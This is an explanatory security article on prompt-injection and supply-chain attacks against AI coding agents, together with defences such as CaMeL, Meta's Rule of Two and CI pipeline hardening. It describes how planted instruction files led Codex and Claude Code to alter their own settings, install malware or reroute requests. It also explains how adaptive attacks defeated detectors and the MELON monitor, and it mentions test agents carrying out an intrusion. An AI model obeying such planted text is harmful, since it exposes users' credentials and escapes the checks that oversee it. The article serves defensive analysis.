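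The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It added the attacker's SSH key to the list of keys the victim's computer accepted for login. It then opened a connection from that computer to the attacker's server, so the attacker could come back through it. Because this connection started from the inside, it could avoid the block that many firewalls put on logins from outside.

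The back door wouldn't have worked on most computers, because logging in required the SSH service to be on and the extension usually lacked the administrator rights to turn it on. Phorion, a Mac security company, also found that a faulty check often made the malware skip turning on the service on Macs, Help Net Security reports. But Phorion warned that the back door could still work on a Mac whose owner had already enabled remote login.

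Cursor got the hosting company to take the attacker's server offline, which cut the connections. Cursor still told affected users to clean their computers, because the planted keys and background scripts could remain after a user uninstalled the extension. The confirmed damage consists of those keys and scripts and the information the malware collected about each machine. Cursor has not reported a successful login by the attacker.

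Cursor at first listed only version 2.1.313 in its notice. It corrected the notice a day later, and the Japanese edition, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, also lists version 2.1.312. The Windows file that Cursor had first listed as 2.1.313 was actually 2.1.312. A company that searched only for 2.1.313 on the first day could have missed infected computers.

It is still unclear how the attacker got the extension into Cursor's marketplace. Cursor replaced its keys and rebuilt the marketplace, which suggests it was worried about the marketplace's own security. It hasn't explained the cause or named a suspect. Phorion said it also found the malicious package on Open VSX, which would mean the attack reached beyond Cursor's marketplace. Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, disputes that the Open VSX version was compromised, and Cursor's notice covers only its own marketplace.

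This attack involved no prompt or AI agent either. The same code would have worked inside a spell-checking extension. Claude Code was useful as a disguise because many developers want it, and their computers often hold valuable credentials.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

The case that Forever Security published on 22 October is different because an agent acted on the attacker's text. Forever sells software that monitors AI agents, and this software stopped a customer's coding agent as it tried to install function-color, a known malicious npm package. Forever traced the attempt to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. The file was written for OpenAI's Codex and disguised as ordinary engineering guidelines.

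No malicious code ran, so there was no known damage. Forever doesn't know who wrote the file or how it reached the computer. David (2026), a security engineer who reviewed the case in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, also treats the file's origin as undetermined. The package belonged to an established malware campaign, so a criminal purpose is likely, but this doesn't identify who planted the file.

Forever's title nevertheless presents the file as something attackers dropped from the web. Its researchers did show that a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click, and can choose the file's name and contents. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the news site BleepingComputer checked the demonstration using a harmless file. But the customer's file could have arrived some other way, such as inside an archive the user had unpacked.

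Codex ignores such a file unless it is in a trusted folder, but it treats Downloads as trusted if the user has already worked there. In tests, Codex first edited its own settings and then installed the package, whatever task the researchers gave it in that folder. The new settings also applied outside the folder, so the attacker's command would run again in later sessions, even on unrelated projects.

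According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), Codex followed the planted instructions in more than 90% of attempts. Most tests replaced the package with a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, on an isolated virtual machine. The length of the file, 13 KB of dull guidance, seems to have mattered, since Codex refused a short request to install the package.

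Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers wrote a different file for it. Their CLAUDE.md asked the agent to change a setting to send its requests to a server they controlled instead of to Anthropic. They disguised the server as a company's internal gateway. Claude made the change about half the time.

Each redirected request carried the user's login token, which the researchers used to take over the account. Their server could also respond in place of Anthropic's model and send the agent commands to run. Claude's training to refuse harmful requests doesn't help then, because Claude isn't producing the responses. In about a fifth of the tests, the researchers got their code to run within the same session.

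These rates apply only after someone has opened an agent in a folder containing the file. Forever says that about half of its customers run coding agents in Downloads, and that about a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser, which could fetch such a file without anyone watching. Its customers may not be typical, and a company can count towards the half even if only a few of its employees run agents in Downloads.

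OpenAI and Anthropic should do more to protect users from malicious instruction files. Forever argues that they have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. But Windows and macOS can mark files that came from the internet, and an agent could check for that mark before following an instruction file. OpenAI could also stop Codex from trusting the Downloads folder, which would inconvenience few people, since it is an odd place to keep a software project.

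## What do the published figures show?

The published figures show that people are planting malicious prompts and that malware has run AI tools on victims' computers, but none measures how many agents outsiders have hijacked. The best-known number, CrowdStrike's figure of 90 organisations, comes from a single malware campaign. Most of the cases in the main academic survey are researchers' demonstrations. Other figures measure how active criminals who use AI are, how fast intruders move, or how often suspicious text turns up.

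### One campaign at 90 organisations

CrowdStrike sells security software and investigates break-ins. It announced in a press release on 24 February 2026 that attackers had injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations, generating commands to steal credentials and cryptocurrency (CrowdStrike, 2026).

The number comes from a paragraph in CrowdStrike's full *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) about the malicious Nx packages of August 2025, which started the AI tools on victims' computers. CrowdStrike reports that it responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running this code, so the figure covers a single campaign.

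The 90 CrowdStrike customers are also those that had the malware, whether or not their AI tools obeyed it. Many Nx victims had no such tool, and many of the tools refused or failed. If each customer had one infected computer, GitGuardian's rates for the Nx attack would imply that the AI search produced a list of files at about eight of the 90 (90 × 0.33 × 0.26). Wiz found stolen files from the search in under a quarter of its cases, which would imply 22 customers at most. The real number could be higher because the search had more chances to succeed at a company with several infected computers, but CrowdStrike doesn't provide that number.

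The press release also puts the number under a different topic. The full report includes Nx among the ways attackers use AI to improve their operations, and covers threats to AI systems in a separate section two pages later. The press release uses the 90 organisations to illustrate the claim that prompts are "the new malware". Either placement is defensible, because the malware used the victims' own tools. But "injecting malicious prompts" suggests that the attacker could only supply text, and the Nx attacker already had code running on every one of these computers.

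The figure of 90 understates the reach of the Nx attack because it counts only CrowdStrike customers. It is good evidence that malware of this kind reached many real companies, but it doesn't show how often a planted email or bug report hijacks an agent.

The same campaign appears in other companies' reports under other names. In its March 2026 report, Mandiant lists a credential stealer called QUIETVAULT among the tools that used AI to search for secrets in real operations. QUIETVAULT is Google's name for the Nx malware, so anyone adding up cases from the two reports would count it twice.

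### AI platforms attacked without a prompt

CrowdStrike's press release also mentions attacks on "AI development platforms". The full report names one, Langflow, which lets people build agents with little programming. From April 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in it to steal credentials, keep their access and install malware, including the Cerber ransomware. The flaw, CVE-2025-3248, is a code-injection vulnerability, not a prompt-injection one. It let attackers run their own code on the server without a model having to read anything.

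Another of its examples is postmark-mcp, a malicious copy of an MCP server that the email company Postmark maintains. The genuine server lets agents send email and look up statistics. The copy also forwarded users' emails to an address the attacker controlled. The attacker didn't have to mislead the agent, because the program it called stole the emails.

| CrowdStrike's example | Method | Did the attack need a model to read the attacker's text? |
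| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 90 customers with Nx malware | Malware that starts installed AI tools | Only for the AI search |
| Langflow | A flaw that let attackers run code | No |
| postmark-mcp | A malicious copy of a trusted program | No |
| A phishing email | Hidden text aimed at an AI email filter | Yes |

The phishing email is the only one of these that is indirect prompt injection. The sender hid text in it to confuse an AI system that sorts suspicious messages, so that the email would be more likely to avoid detection. CrowdStrike doesn't describe the filter taking any action in another system.

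CrowdStrike adds that such techniques "have not yet demonstrated consistent effectiveness at scale". This is probably the report's most useful sentence for judging the threat, but the press release omits it.

### Busier attackers and faster intrusions

The press release's headline gives an 89% rise in "AI-enabled attacks". In the full report, 89% is the rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", meaning groups that use AI. The figure seems to include all of a group's attacks, whether or not they involved AI. One chart of AI threats includes a 134% rise, apparently for a ransomware group that CrowdStrike calls PUNK SPIDER. Elsewhere, the report gives 134% as the rise in all of that group's observed intrusions, which reached 198 in 2025, which implies about 85 the year before.

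These groups use AI for their own work. PUNK SPIDER has used it to write scripts that extract passwords from backup software. North Korean operatives use it to create fake job applicants, and then to do the jobs they are hired for. The Russian group FANCY BEAR put prompts inside malware, which sent them to an outside model and ran the commands that came back. CrowdStrike found this malware no more effective than traditional malware. None of these attacks requires the victim to use an AI agent.

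It isn't clear that AI made the groups busier. CrowdStrike doesn't explain how it decided which groups were AI-enabled, and investigators have more chances to notice AI use by a group that attacks often. If they noticed it in 1% of attacks, they would have an 86% chance of spotting it at least once in a group with 198 attacks (1 − 0.99¹⁹⁸), and a 57% chance in a group with 85. If CrowdStrike chose the groups by what it saw in 2025, it would tend to pick those that were unusually busy that year. Their attacks would then have risen from 2024 even if AI had made no difference.

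CrowdStrike's 29-minute average breakout time is closer to the subject because it measures lateral movement. Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to get from the first system to others. The average covers criminal intrusions by any method and doesn't separate out any that used a victim's AI agent.

| Year | Average breakout time |
| --- | --- |
| 2021 | 98 minutes |
| 2022 | 84 minutes |
| 2023 | 62 minutes |
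| 2024 | 48 minutes |
| 2025 | 29 minutes |

More than half of the fall since 2021 had happened by 2023, before many companies had agents worth hijacking. AI may have contributed to the rest, as CrowdStrike believes, but the average can't show how much. The "65% increase in speed" that CrowdStrike reports for 2025 is the same change as the 40% drop in time, from 48 minutes to 29.

Intruders can be fast without AI. CrowdStrike also cites a case in which data theft began within four minutes, and does not mention the attackers using AI. They persuaded an employee of a US law firm to let them into a workstation through Microsoft's remote-help tool. A firewall blocked their first attempt to send files out, so they switched to Google Drive. CrowdStrike detected them before they had finished.

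The average time might not include attacks that hijack an agent. An outsider who submits a malicious ticket hasn't broken into a first machine, so there is no obvious moment to start timing.

In August, CrowdStrike (2026) published newer figures, but no new count of organisations where attackers had used malicious prompts. It reported that "detection leads" triggered by AI agents grew 2.5 times as fast as those triggered by people. This ratio doesn't show how fast either grew, since it could mean 25% against 10%, or 250% against 100%. A lead is only something for an analyst to look into, and a coding agent could presumably trigger one by opening a credentials file at its user's request.

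Some of the most alarming recent figures come from attacks in which the agents worked for the attacker from the beginning. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then assembled a group of agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and some written instructions. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. A blog post by the security company Check Point describes a single operator who used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to breach nine Mexican government agencies and expose roughly 400 million records.

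Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes attackers now bypassing a commercial model's safeguards by planting a configuration file, which an agent loads and trusts in every session. The file resembles the instruction files that outsiders can put in pull requests. But Check Point is discussing how attackers misuse commercial models, so the agents seem to be the attackers' own.

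### Counting the stages of 36 attacks

Brodt and colleagues analysed 36 promptware cases from February 2023 to January 2026 and counted how many of their seven stages each case went through. In the abstract, they report at least 21 attacks with four or more stages. The figure is at least 15 in the introduction and 22 in the results.

| Period | Cases | Four stages | Five stages | Four or more | Included lateral movement |
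| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 9 | 6 | 15 | 8 |
| Total | 36 | 13 | 9 | 22 | 11 |

The figure of 15 in the introduction covers only the latest period. The source of the 21 is less clear, although "at least 21" is still true if the total is 22. Adding up the stages in the paper's case-by-case list also gives 22.

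The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports in a note that lateral movement appears in eight of 21 cases. The note is part of a series that the association produces with AI assistance, so the figure needs checking, and it does match the paper. The 21 are all the cases from the latest period, including six that went through only two or three stages.

Across the whole survey, 11 cases included lateral movement, and each had at least four stages. Lateral movement therefore appeared in 11 of the 22 multi-stage attacks, or half. The share is not eight of 21, because those eight cases come from a different group of 21 than the multi-stage attacks counted in the abstract.

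These totals depend on the survey's loose definitions of persistence and lateral movement. Of the 22 that reach four stages, five do so only because the survey counts text waiting in an email, message or record as persistence. In three of the eight recent cases it counts as lateral movement, the agent only misused its permissions on the machine where it was already running. In the other five, the attack reached other applications, code repositories or users.

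Brodt and colleagues describe a steady increase in the number of stages. The share of cases with four or more stages rose from none of three in 2023 to seven of 12 (58%) in 2024 and 15 of 21 (71%) in the latest period, but the last rise could easily be due to chance. They also chose prominent cases. A researcher who wants attention has a reason to publish an attack that goes further than earlier ones, so the increase may reflect what researchers find interesting more than what criminals do.

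Nearly all the cases the paper calls "incidents" are researchers' demonstrations, including all eight recent ones with lateral movement. Most of the targets were real products, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and Cursor, so the survey is good evidence that these products were vulnerable, but it can't show how often anyone other than researchers attacked them.

Brodt and colleagues single out the Freysa case as the first with a real financial impact. In November 2024, someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over $47,000. Freysa was a public game whose organisers had invited players to try this, so although the money was real, taking it wasn't theft in the usual sense.

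### Malicious text on websites and in prompts

Google looked for prompt injections that people had planted on the public web. In a study from April 2026, it searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. The search had three steps:

1. A program picked out pages with typical phrases, such as "if you are an AI".
2. Google's Gemini model judged what the text was for and whether it looked out of place on the page.
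3. People checked the results.

The second and third steps were necessary because most of the pages that matched were articles and research papers about prompt injection.

Many of the genuine injections were pranks, such as hidden instructions for an AI assistant to change its tone. Some site owners wanted assistants to add context to a summary, recommend their business over others or stay off the site. One tried to send AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of injections meant to steal data and several meant to delete the files on a user's computer. It published one of the deletion examples, which it thought was unlikely to work. Most of the people writing injections seemed to be experimenting or joking.

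People quote a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't say how many pages that was. A rise from 50 pages to 66 could be chance, while a rise from 5,000 to 6,600 would be much harder to dismiss as chance. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the archive's snapshots. A snapshot of 3 billion pages is 50% larger than one of 2 billion, and would contain more malicious pages even if they had become no more common.

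The study also can't show whether any agent read these pages or obeyed them. But it may miss a lot, because Google searched for known phrases and would overlook unusual wording. The archive leaves out most social media and any site that requires a login. It also excludes email and private ticket queues, where an attacker would put text meant for a company's internal agent.

Google saw no significant number of advanced attacks and thinks attackers haven't yet used researchers' methods at scale, though it expects both the scale and the sophistication of attacks to grow. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the company Forcepoint also found both harmless and malicious injections on the web. Forcepoint's findings make it more certain that people are planting such text, but they don't confirm the 32% rise.

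Check Point's figures come from prompts that its products inspect, so they are closer to actual use. Check Point Research found that detections of longer malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of observed prompts. That implies about 0.2% in March.

A detection here means only that software classified a prompt as malicious. The model may not have obeyed the prompt, and there may have been no attacker. If the software wrongly flagged five in every 1,000 harmless prompts, about half of May's detections would be false alarms. Check Point's public summary doesn't include an error rate or the total number of prompts or customers. A new detection rule or one large customer testing its defences could cause a jump like this. It's also unclear whether the 1% covers all prompts or only long ones, because a chart in the company's blog shows the detection rate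 by payload size.

Check Point also infers indirect prompt injections from the length of an attack instead of counting them directly. Attacks hidden in documents or aimed at agents tend to be longer, so length is a reasonable clue, but a user can also paste a long jailbreak into a chatbot.

Check Point draws a stronger conclusion from the same detections in its blog than in its research summary. In the summary, it writes that the pattern suggests indirect prompt injection is becoming "more operationally relevant". In the blog, it writes that the technique has already moved from proof of concept to "operational threat", and a few paragraphs later it lists the products it sells to counter it.

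A separate Check Point figure, which often appears nearby, shows that "high-risk prompts" doubled from 2% to 4% in a year. In these prompts, employees might reveal sensitive data to an AI service. Check Point says that most of this exposure comes from ordinary approved use.

### What Mandiant saw and what it tested

Mandiant's reports carry weight because its staff investigate real break-ins, but the reports also describe tests that clients pay for, and the two are easy to confuse. In its March 2026 report, Mandiant calls prompt injection a "premier attack vector", and the evidence it gives is from its own tests. In one, the testers hid instructions in a one-by-one-pixel image, where the model could read them but a person couldn't see them.

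A test of this kind shows that a particular application was vulnerable, but not how often criminals try the same attack, because the testers have permission, choose the method and keep going until they find something. Clients who order an AI security test may also differ from those who don't, perhaps because they are more careful than average or already suspect a problem.

In the same report, Mandiant found that the most pressing problems were rarely attacks specific to AI. Many companies had no list of their AI systems or of the software those systems depended on. One company's application used another firm's model over the internet, yet its leaders feared that someone would steal its model or poison its training data, neither of which it had. The flaws Mandiant found were more ordinary, such as developers storing chatbot conversations in the browser's history.

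The September edition adds real incidents, all connected with TeamPCP. Help Net Security writes that the group "used" prompt injection against AI coding and security tools, but SecurityBrief Asia, covering Google's account of the same group, describes only "efforts to manipulate" the tools. This is still the best evidence in these reports that a criminal group has aimed prompt injection at such tools.

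The $50,000 cloud bill in Help Net Security's headline came from an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive requests in less than an hour, with no attacker involved. In the same report, the private code that left a company went to Mandiant's own testers. A reader who skims the article could easily mistake both incidents for real attacks.

### Is the threat still mostly demonstrations?

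In an article for SC Media, the security company Sophos calls the threat "still mostly theory", because the best-known examples are demonstrations. It adds that the threat is no longer confined to labs, and bases this on Google's 32% rise.

Researchers have taken credentials from live products made by Anthropic, Google and Amazon, so "mostly theory" understates what the demonstrations have shown. Vendors don't need to wait for a criminal to do the same before fixing the flaws. The phrase is about right for real attacks with hijacked agents, because the known cases are few and mostly incomplete. Nobody has proved how Cline's token was stolen, security software stopped the agent that read a planted file in a Downloads folder, and no public report names a theft by TeamPCP that depended on a prompt. The strongest case is probably the intrusion in which, according to Mandiant, someone hijacked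 a developer's coding session and went on to steal GitHub tokens.

The judgement doesn't fit stolen credentials or malware that runs an installed agent, since the Drift and Nx attacks each had many real victims.

OpenAI's agents carried out the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 during testing, and no outside adversary had hijacked them. The incident is therefore evidence of how well a developer can control its own agents, but it provides little evidence of how often outsiders can take over someone else's.

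Security companies have an interest in making the threat look large. Most of the exaggeration is in how their headlines and blog posts present the numbers, and the longer reports behind them are usually more careful. CrowdStrike's remark that prompt injection hasn't worked consistently at scale deserves extra weight because it doesn't help sell a product. The same is true of Google's finding that most injections on the web were crude.

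The companies could also be missing attacks, because a hijacked agent's requests look normal in the logs. If investigators recognise and report one harmful hijacking in ten, 20 hijackings would produce two public cases on average, and 500 would produce 50. The short list of known cases is compatible with a fair number of hidden hijackings, but hard to reconcile with hundreds unless investigators are missing nearly all of them.

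## What limits the damage, and how would defenders notice?

Limiting what an agent can reach is more dependable than training its model to ignore planted text. The most resistant models of 2026 reject nearly all injections in their makers' tests, but some attacks still work if the attacker can keep trying. Narrow permissions and checks outside the model reduce the harm from those attacks, usually by removing useful capabilities from the agent. A hijacked agent leaves traces, but investigators can connect them to the planted text only if the logs include what the agent read as well as what it did.

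### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence against prompt injection with a fixed set of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

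The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked the defended system in several ways. In one, a language model wrote variations of a malicious text, a program tried them on the system and scored the results, and the model rewrote the best ones. In another, they trained the attacking model on its own successful attacks. They also held an online competition with over 500 participants.

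| What the defence does | Defence | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marks the trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
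| Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

MELON, one of these defences, runs the agent normally, then again with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the returned text must have prompted it, so MELON flags an injection. The attackers beat it by adding an instruction for any system summarising their text to ignore the malicious part.

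The detectors, by contrast, failed because many successful injections looked like routine office rules, such as a policy that anyone who moves a meeting must also delete a certain file. A detector that flagged every such text would also block many genuine rules.

Unlike a stranger writing to a ticket queue, these attackers had plenty of computing power and many attempts, and they could see how confident a detector was in each verdict. The study shows that stopping most fixed attacks is poor evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker, but it does not show that the defences are useless. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer because detectors stop unsophisticated attacks. Most of the injections Google found on the web were unsophisticated.

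### Do newer models resist better?

In some tests, models differ widely in how often indirect prompt injection succeeds against them. The best independent baseline is a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, most of them from 2025. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Competitors could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, so an outside attacker without that information would probably succeed less often.

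Even so, every model failed against at least one attack. Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. One template, which told the model it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports results against attackers who refine their attack text. The table gives the results with extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before acting. The safeguards are probes that inspect incoming text. The browser test also uses a classifier that can block the agent's actions.

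| Setting | Attempts that worked, without safeguards | Scenarios broken | Attempts that worked, with safeguards | Scenarios broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.8 had succeeded in about 7% of attempts in coding and in computer use, and in 31.5% in browsing. The improvement is large, but the remaining browsing successes were all in 11 scenarios. Each scenario allowed ten attempts, so the 3.70% rate means about 48 successes, and more than 40% of attempts in those 11 scenarios worked. An attacker who found a similar weakness would usually need only a few attempts.

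The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* refers to the zero in the table, which comes from Anthropic's test of its own product with its strongest safeguards on. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real situations, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 2.3%. The coding result may also overstate Opus 5's resistance, because the attacking program had trained on earlier models.

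So far, attack success rates of zero have not held up well in later tests. In February, according to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but the later Opus 4.8 failed in 7% of attempts in July's coding test. Either the attacks had improved or the model had got worse. The February results also varied widely by setting. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%.

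Comparisons between companies' models are even less reliable. Anthropic ran 1,130 attacks from a later round of the public competition and estimated that an attacker had a 2.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Opus 5, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's own tests ranked the two GPT models in the opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% against Sol and 2.94% against Luna.

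The same article gives a rate of only 0.05% for direct attacks on Sol written by an automated attacker called GPT-Red. But OpenAI had used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 to resist injection, so the lower figure is encouraging about GPT-Red's attacks but weaker evidence about attacks from other sources.

### CaMeL and decisions outside the model

Another approach accepts that a model will sometimes obey planted text, and has ordinary software decide which of its actions go ahead. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to send a contract to the address in a supplier's latest email:

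1. One model, which sees the request but not the email, writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The plan is to find the email, extract the address and send the contract there.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address.
3. The software running the plan keeps a record of where each value came from. The contract came from the company's files, and the address came from an outsider's email.
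4. Before the contract goes out, a fixed policy checks whether a company file may go to an address with that origin. If not, the software blocks the message or asks the employee.

Instructions in the email could make the second model return the wrong address, but they couldn't add a step to the plan, because the model that wrote the plan never received them. The policy also applies regardless of how the instructions are worded.

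*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, which controls the agent's access to the system as a whole. A sandbox that permits outgoing email would let through a plausible message containing secrets, while CaMeL can block it based on where its contents came from. A company can use CaMeL without retraining the model or having access to its internals. But some features of Python make it hard to prove in advance where data can flow, so CaMeL's guarantees are weaker than they might look.

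Someone also has to write the policies, and a fixed plan suits some jobs better than others. A payment assistant's steps can usually be set from the start, but a coding agent repairing a failed test has to read the error before it can choose its next step, and attackers can plant text in errors too.

Policies that restrict an agent's actions also can't correct its bad judgements. If planted text convinces an AI code reviewer that a flaw is harmless, the reviewer's only action is to post a comment, which the policy has to allow because that is the reviewer's job.

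### The Rule of Two and a pull-request reviewer

Developers who can't rebuild their agents around CaMeL can still decide which abilities to combine. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the "lethal trifecta", Willison's three conditions for data theft, into a design rule. Until models can reliably refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
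- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The rule covers sabotage as well as theft, because the third property includes making changes.

An automated pull-request reviewer usually has all three properties: it reads strangers' code, runs in an environment that holds a GITHUB_TOKEN and a model API key, and posts comments. A project has to give something up to remove any one of them.

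| Property removed | How the reviewer would work | What the project loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrustworthy input | It reviews only changes from trusted members | Automatic review of strangers' code, which may need it most |
| Sensitive access | It runs on a machine with no credentials or private files, and a separate program posts its text | Reviews that use private documents, and tests that need passwords |
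| Changing or communicating | It drafts a review, and a maintainer reads it before posting | Quick replies to contributors, and some of the maintainer's time |

For most public projects, removing the sensitive access seems the best tradeoff, because the code is public anyway. This takes some engineering because the reviewer still needs a model, so a program on another machine has to hold the model key and forward the reviewer's requests.

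A stranger could still manipulate this reviewer into missing a flaw. The rule doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's answer, which Meta counts among the less serious outcomes. That ranking is reasonable for a travel assistant, but a reviewer's only output is its answer. A project that relies on automatic review to merge code also needs a person to check the code.

The rule also applies to only one session at a time, so two agents can have all three properties between them. In OpenAI's workflow for finding duplicate issues, one pass read a stranger's issue and wrote a file, and a pass with more privileges loaded that file. To satisfy the rule there, the developer has to treat anything an agent writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted too.

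Meta allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. For example, it could browse the internet without access to internal systems, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it gains that access. The change has to be one-way, because planted text may still be in the agent's context. Meta also admits that some popular uses won't fit the rule and that a user may approve a warning without reading it.

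### What each pipeline countermeasure stops

Isbarov and colleagues tested several countermeasures on the live GitHub workflows they had attacked. They used the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests, plus five ordinary review tasks to see how much each measure interfered with normal reviews.

| Countermeasure | Attacks that still worked | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
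| Don't save the GITHUB_TOKEN on the runner | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's commands | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files from the proposed code | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Start the agent only for trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Token, command and Markdown measures together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Those three plus the author check | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

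The setting `persist-credentials: false` stops GitHub's checkout step from saving the job's token on the runner. It prevented three token thefts and had no drawbacks. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository that uses the checkout step, with or without an AI agent. The setting doesn't protect the model key, which the attacker takes from a running program.

Removing the commands that read files and settings stopped all four credential thefts tested, including the theft of the Gemini key, but it also broke the one ordinary task that needed a command line. Other researchers have extracted secrets through harmless-looking commands, so this result is weaker evidence about credential theft in general.

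A workflow could load instruction files only from the project's main branch, so that the agent keeps the owner's guidance and treats any version an outsider submits as another file to review. A model susceptible to prompt injection might still obey the outsider's version. The researchers tested a blunter defence that deletes every Markdown file from the outsider's code before the agent starts. It stopped all six attacks that used an instruction file, but it also prevented the agent from reviewing changes to documentation, which loading from the main branch would still allow.

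Either version has to cover every type of file that an agent trusts, including custom commands and tools. Vendors decide which files their agents trust, so a project's list will go out of date.

A thief can do much less with a narrow token, such as one that can only post comments, and the Nx attacker depended on a token that could create a branch. But taking away the agent's permission to merge stopped none of the nine attacks, because they stole a credential, misled the review or ran up a bill without merging anything. Cline's triage job had a narrow token too, and an attacker could still have got from there to the publish tokens through a shared cache, so jobs that strangers can start need their own cache.

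Starting the agent only for trusted authors stopped all nine attacks in the test, but that result was almost guaranteed because all nine came from outsiders. This restriction wouldn't help against a malicious instruction file that somebody had already merged.

A project can require a maintainer's **approval before a run** of the AI reviewer. Isbarov and colleagues don't score this defense, because they were testing automatic review and a reviewer that waits for a maintainer isn't automatic. The protection depends on how well the maintainer inspects the submission, and that inspection should start with any change to an instruction file.

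Two attacks, a misleading pull-request description and the inflated bill, still worked against the token, command and Markdown measures combined. Limiting the length of text sent to the model would reduce the bill. As many tasks could be completed with all three measures as with the command or Markdown measure alone, so those two seem to break the same task. Five tasks give only a rough estimate of the lost functionality, and a project that reviews a lot of documentation would lose more than this suggests.

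A public project would benefit from adopting these three measures and having a person decide what to merge. The author check is worth adding if outsiders can wait for a human reviewer.

### Identities and permissions for company agents

A company's internal agents have access to more systems than an AI code reviewer on a CI runner, and the company can't remove the emails and tickets the agents need to read. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends controlling what agents can do with their access. It reports no test results, but several of the attacks on real products support its advice.

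OpenAI wants each agent to have its own identity instead of borrowing an employee's. When someone gives the agent a task, the company's systems create a token that records the agent, the person and the purpose. The agent exchanges it for a short-lived credential that works for one resource and one kind of action. In AppOmni's test on ServiceNow, the agents had the administrator's full access. A credential limited to the ticket under discussion would have kept them out of the private ticket.

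The guide's example of an invoice agent shows why a spending limit isn't enough. The agent detects that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The supplier and the amount may be within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do, so the request should go to a person.

Short-lived credentials help mainly against theft. If the thief took Cline's npm token during the suspicious nightly jobs, the token still worked two weeks later, when someone published the unauthorised release. A one-hour token would have expired by then. Short lifetimes do much less against a hijacked agent, which receives a new credential whenever it needs one. They also failed to stop the UNC6426 intruders, who controlled a pipeline job that could request new credentials.

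Default roles matter because many customers never change them. In AgentCore, a broad default role let anyone with one agent's leaked credentials access the other agents. A new agent should start with access only to its own resources, and its owner should have to grant any further access. Updates can also widen access. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write, and recommends blocking that ability until someone reviews it.

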